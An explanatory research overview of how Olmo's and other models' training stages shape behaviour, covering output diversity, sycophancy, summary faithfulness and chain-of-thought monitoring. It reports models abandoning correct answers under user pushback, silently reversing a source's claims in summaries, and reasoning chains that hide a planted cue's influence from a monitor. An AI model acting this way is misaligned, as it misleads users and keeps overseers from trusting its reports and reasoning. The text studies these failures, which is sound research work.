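Olmo's developers deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into midtraining, a late phase of building the base model, so the base model isn't a neutral starting point either. Midtraining raised the 32-billion-weight model's average on mathematics benchmarks from 48.4 to 69.7 before any post-training. It also affected the results of later reinforcement learning. When the developers applied the same RL-Zero training to two early base models, the one with too little reasoning data in midtraining never learned to write longer answers or check its work.

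*Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B by reinforcement learning. Correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, and random rewards, which carry no information about the right answer, still raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from such rewards. One explanation is that training strengthened the Qwen model's existing habit of working through problems by writing program code, even though it couldn't run the code. Another is that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining and reinforcement learning brought out the memorised answers.

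Olmo's developers ran the same kind of control and found that random rewards did not improve RL-Zero on any of their benchmarks. They take this as evidence that they had removed test questions from the training data, but the result could also mean that Olmo lacks Qwen's useful habit. Either way, a gain on one Qwen model is weak evidence for a new reward or algorithm unless the researchers also test a random reward and a different model family.

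Rankings based on human votes have a different weakness, as one case suggests that tuning for style can move a model a long way up. In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. That score put it in second place, but it belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation. TechCrunch reported that the version Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta didn't publish how the two versions' training differed, so nobody outside the company can tell whether RLHF, DPO or something else caused the change.

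Distillation makes it even harder to credit a model's abilities to a particular training method, because they may come from another model's training. Muse Glimmer learned from the larger Muse Spark even in pretraining, 95% of which trained it to match Spark's next-token probabilities. Its developers also collected high-scoring answers from Spark's reinforcement learning and RLHF runs as training data, and removed those that revealed which model had written them. A student trained on such answers may be labelled "SFT" even though much of what it learned came from reinforcement learning on its teacher.

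## Differences that benchmark scores miss: variety, sycophancy and use of written reasoning

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), DPO raised the MMLU score of Olmo 3's seven-billion-weight Instruct model from 56.3% to 57.5%, but also made the model more than twice as likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Most benchmarks can't detect this because they score one answer per question, without a follow-up objection. They also miss changes in how much a model's answers vary and in whether its written reasoning affects its answer.

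### How much the answers vary

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured variety on 15 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints and removed any separate reasoning section, so they compared only the final answers. Their main measure relies on a network that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The variety of $K$ answers is

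$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If three answers have cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with one another, the average is 0.8 and the variety is 0.2.

The table shows how much each training stage changed variety, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
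|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93 |

The outputs lost variety in meaning rather than wording. For stories, a measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A user who asks Think for several stories will therefore get similar plots told in different words.

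Instruct starts from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had 38% of the base model's variety. A second round of SFT, on Instruct's data, raised this to 62%. SFT therefore reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another, so the table alone does not show that SFT reduces variety most in one line and that DPO plays a larger part in the other.

The paper's explanation is that Think's SFT answers came from only two models, while Instruct's came from a wider range. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts and in whether they include reasoning. No run changed only the number of source models. The effect of DPO is just as hard to isolate, because Think and Instruct used different preference pairs and Think already had little variety before DPO.

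RL-Zero's 93% calls for similar caution, because these models also improved little over the base model on most of the tasks. Reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of answers more on the prompts used in training than on other prompts. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training prompts and found that the answers became steadily less varied in wording, logic and meaning during RLVR.

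Suppressing Think's written reasoning lowered its accuracy by up to 32 points. It also tested whether the habit of reasoning first was limiting variety. The paper reports that variety did not recover, and on 12 tasks its average was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. But the detailed results show an exception for summaries of Reddit posts, where variety doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Much of that extra variety may come from bad summaries, because an AI judge preferred them to human-written ones only 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2% with reasoning.

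### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

A model that stops making mistakes loses variety, because wrong answers differ from right ones and from each other. To separate this effect from real narrowing, the researchers measured variety again among the correct answers only. They attribute about 83% of the loss to real narrowing on IFEval, 57–64% in mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on the programming tests MBPP and HumanEval, respectively.

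The order of the tasks is more reliable than the percentages. The paper's average scores for the final Think model imply higher shares for several tasks, including about 70% in mathematics and 65% on MBPP. The base model also solves few of the programming problems, so there are few correct answers to compare.

Narrowing matters to anyone who samples more than one answer. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, mostly because Think was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison uses two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for the mathematics version of RL-Zero but only 7 for Think with its reasoning suppressed, and Think's correct answers in that mode were half as varied.

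Variety can change which model does better when each gets several attempts. Think solved more HumanEval problems than Instruct on the first attempt (87.7% to 81.2%), but Instruct solved more within 16 attempts (98.2% to 95.7%). Contested questions have no correct answer to converge on, and Think lost 78% of the base model's variety on a set of prompts about values. The measure can't show which viewpoints disappeared, or whether any did, since a model could express the same range of views in more similar language.

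### Giving in to the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to please the user rather than tell the truth. Blank and colleagues studied one form of it with a two-turn test. A model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, and the user then objects, for example with "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones. The researchers used 11 objections and 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly, so differences in knowledge could not affect the result.

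Olmo 3 Instruct gave in 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. Part of its preference data came from delta learning, which always marked Qwen3 32B's answers as preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's. The larger Qwen model gave in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. DPO on these pairs alone produced a rate of 38.1%, and reversing the labels reduced it to 0.6%.

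The reversed labels also lowered the MMLU score to 39.3%, partly because the model often failed to give a readable answer. A model that has learned to imitate a much weaker one may keep its answers for reasons that have little to do with resisting pressure.

The results from other pairs of teachers, the models that wrote the answers, are therefore more informative. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on the same prompts with different teacher pairs from the Qwen, OLMo 2 and Llama families. They predicted each student's rate from

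$$\ln \frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

Here $s_C$ is how often the teacher that wrote the chosen answers gave in, and $s_R$ is the same rate for the teacher that wrote the rejected ones. The idea comes from DPO's implicit reward, which is also the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. If one teacher writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the labels reward whatever the first is more likely to write than the second. For the original Qwen pair, the value is about 3.1.

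This quantity explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). Larger models were often more sycophantic, so the result could partly reflect differences in the teachers' size or ability. The OLMo 2 family helps to separate these explanations because its smaller teacher was more sycophantic than its larger one (46.4% compared with 27.1%). Preferring the smaller model's answers raised the student's rate from 12.5% to 17.9%, while preferring the larger model's answers resulted in a rate of 11.9%. But teacher sycophancy can't be the whole explanation, because two Llama teachers with nearly equal rates (26.3% and 24.2%) produced a student with a rate of 21.9%.

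SFT on the chosen answers from Olmo's full preference dataset raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other preference methods, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, raised it at least as much as DPO did. Training on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers therefore seems to teach more of the behaviour than imitating the chosen answers does.

### Why filtering the data didn't help

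Earlier research on RLHF, cited by Blank and colleagues, pointed to a more direct cause of sycophancy. In the analysis by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, the reward model learns to favour agreement with the user from preference data that favour it, and optimisation then amplifies this tendency. A developer could check the labels for this bias.

Olmo's preference data showed no sign of it. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none contained the behaviour in the test. An AI judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen 10.6% of the time.

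Blank and colleagues then looked for pairs that might encourage sycophancy in less obvious ways. They compared the model's internal activations on the chosen and rejected answers in each pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely the difference matched the change that DPO had caused on the test questions. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs had little effect on sycophancy, although in earlier work the same method had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour with 30,000 pairs. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen Qwen pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 14.3%, and training on 75,000 produced 31.1%, about the same as the full dataset. The sycophancy seems to come from small effects across many pairs, so a developer would do better to check the teachers than to search for bad examples.

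DPO doesn't always have this effect. The rate for the official eight-billion-weight Tülu 3 model fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO. Its developers drew answers from many models and used an AI judge to choose between them. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with the Qwen pairs, the rate rose to 27.0%.

The test covers only one kind of sycophancy, and small changes to it alter the results. When the user named a particular wrong option, Olmo gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after, so DPO could hardly have raised the rate. Qwen3 0.6B, the apparently firm teacher, gave in 0.6% of the time in the main test but 59.1% in this version. Its low rate in the main test may mean only that it repeats its answer unless the user suggests another. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not defend their first answer.

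### Changing what a source says

DPO can also affect how a model reports claims it has learned to reject. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise short documents that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. Each document had two versions, one with a claim the model accepts and one with the opposing claim. An accurate summary reports the document's claim in either case, though it may add a separate disclaimer. They subtracted the share of accurate summaries for opposing claims from the share for accepted claims.

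DPO increased this gap from 6.3 to 26.1 percentage points in Tülu 3 8B, from 4.2 to 31.2 in Tülu 3 70B, and from 5.0 to 11.3 in Olmo 3 7B. On documents about sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, Tülu 3 70B reversed the source's claim without warning in 6.2% of summaries before DPO and 46.9% after.

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data penalised accurate summaries of harmful claims. That can't be the only cause, because DPO still added 11.5 points in a training run without safety data. DPO also made Tülu 3 8B less likely to give up a correct answer and more likely to misreport a claim it rejects. It could do both by making the model stick more firmly to what it has learned, but neither study tested this.

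Chain-of-thought prompting didn't solve the problem. It increased the gap for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct from 26.1 to 40.7 points. GPT-4o's reasoning often discussed the summary's structure or style without mentioning that the claim had changed, so a person checking the reasoning would not have been alerted to the change.

### Whether written reasoning changes the answer

Written reasoning could lead a model to its answer, or justify one it would have given anyway. To find out which, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared models' answers before and after a chain of thought. The multiple-choice questions covered common sense, analytical reasoning and graduate-level science, and most came from datasets on which chain-of-thought prompting brings little benefit.

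| Type of model | Examples | Answers changed by the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5 Instruct, Llama 8B Instruct | 25% |
| Trained to reason with reinforcement learning | Qwen3 32B, QwQ-32B | 24% |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen, R1-Distill-Llama | 65% |

The distilled models often corrected an initial mistake, but this didn't make them clearly better overall. The instruction-tuned models often reached similar accuracy while changing far fewer answers. When the reasoning models changed an answer, they were more likely than the instruction-tuned models to end up with the right answer.

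A chain of thought can matter without changing the answer, for example by ruling out an alternative. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. For the instruction-tuned models, this probability usually stayed flat except on hard science questions. For the distilled models, it rose, often sharply near the end. It was mostly flat for Qwen3 but moved more for QwQ, even when QwQ's answer stayed the same.

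The cause of these differences is uncertain. The distilled models were less sure of their answers before reasoning, so the chain of thought had more room to change them. They were also trained on R1's long solutions and had no RLHF, and the comparison doesn't separate these factors.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) also found large differences between models from the same company in how far their answers depended on the written steps. On mathematics, dependence was 91% for a 32-billion-weight R1 model and 4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. On classifying the sentiment of a text, it was 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.1% for GPT-5.4. The paper attributes the differences to reinforcement learning, but the R1 model of that size is distilled, so its result fits the pattern that Lewis-Lim and colleagues found. Grok 4 was an exception, because its sentiment answers depended less on the steps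 with reasoning on (1.4%) than with it off (7%).

### Whether the reasoning reveals what influenced it

Even reasoning that changes the answer can leave out the real reason for it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. To test this, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option. They counted the chain as unfaithful if the model switched to that option without acknowledging the cue's role.

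The researchers expected unfaithful chains to have little influence on the answer, because the cue should have settled it before the reasoning began. But in some distilled models, the probability of the suggested answer rose step by step through a chain that never acknowledged the cue. In the reasoning models, that probability was often high from the start, even when the chain did acknowledge the cue. Testing whether a chain affects the answer therefore can't establish whether the chain gives the real reasons for it.

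*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a larger test, with six kinds of hint and 12 open reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young reports that training method and model family predicted these rates better than size did. However, the models came from nine families with different base models and data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training method. The rates also depend on how the chains are classified. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 chains in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

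Following one model through training gives better evidence. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained Qwen3 4B and a small model distilled from R1 with GRPO. A separate language model, the monitor, read the chains of thought and tried to detect when something such as a hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced cases it caught multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly cleared, so 80% and 70% give 0.56.

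Monitoring scores mostly rose early and then stalled. Training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but it fell by 0.04 by step 800. Training on a mixture that also included code, science and instruction following raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. The early gains are somewhat inflated because they use the best checkpoint from that period. Better task performance did not reliably come with better monitoring scores.

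Instruction-following data seemed to help most. Qwen3 4B peaked at 0.542 without such data and reached 0.639 after a further stage of training on it, although that run was also longer. Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to more attention to the prompt and less varied output, not to answers depending more on the reasoning. Less varied output makes repeated samples less useful, but it may also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor.

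Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps someone predict its other answers. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Another model then predicts its decision about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

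$$\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise the accuracy of the predictions from 70% to 79%, the score is 9/30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues applied this test to Olmo 3's checkpoints. In both the Think and Instruct lines, the final models scored higher than the base model, and Olmo 3.1 Think reached 34.3% after its extended reinforcement learning. The main drop came in Instruct's SFT stage, which started from a Think checkpoint and lowered its score. In the seven-billion-weight model, the same stage had restored some of the variety in the answers.

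Developers can also train for faithfulness directly, but the scores may then become misleading. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) used DPO to improve Qwen2.5 7B's scores on several faithfulness tests, then examined the chains with the largest changes. Some had become more consistent with the model's answers. Others had become shorter or justified the answer after the fact, a problem that faithfulness tests are meant to detect.
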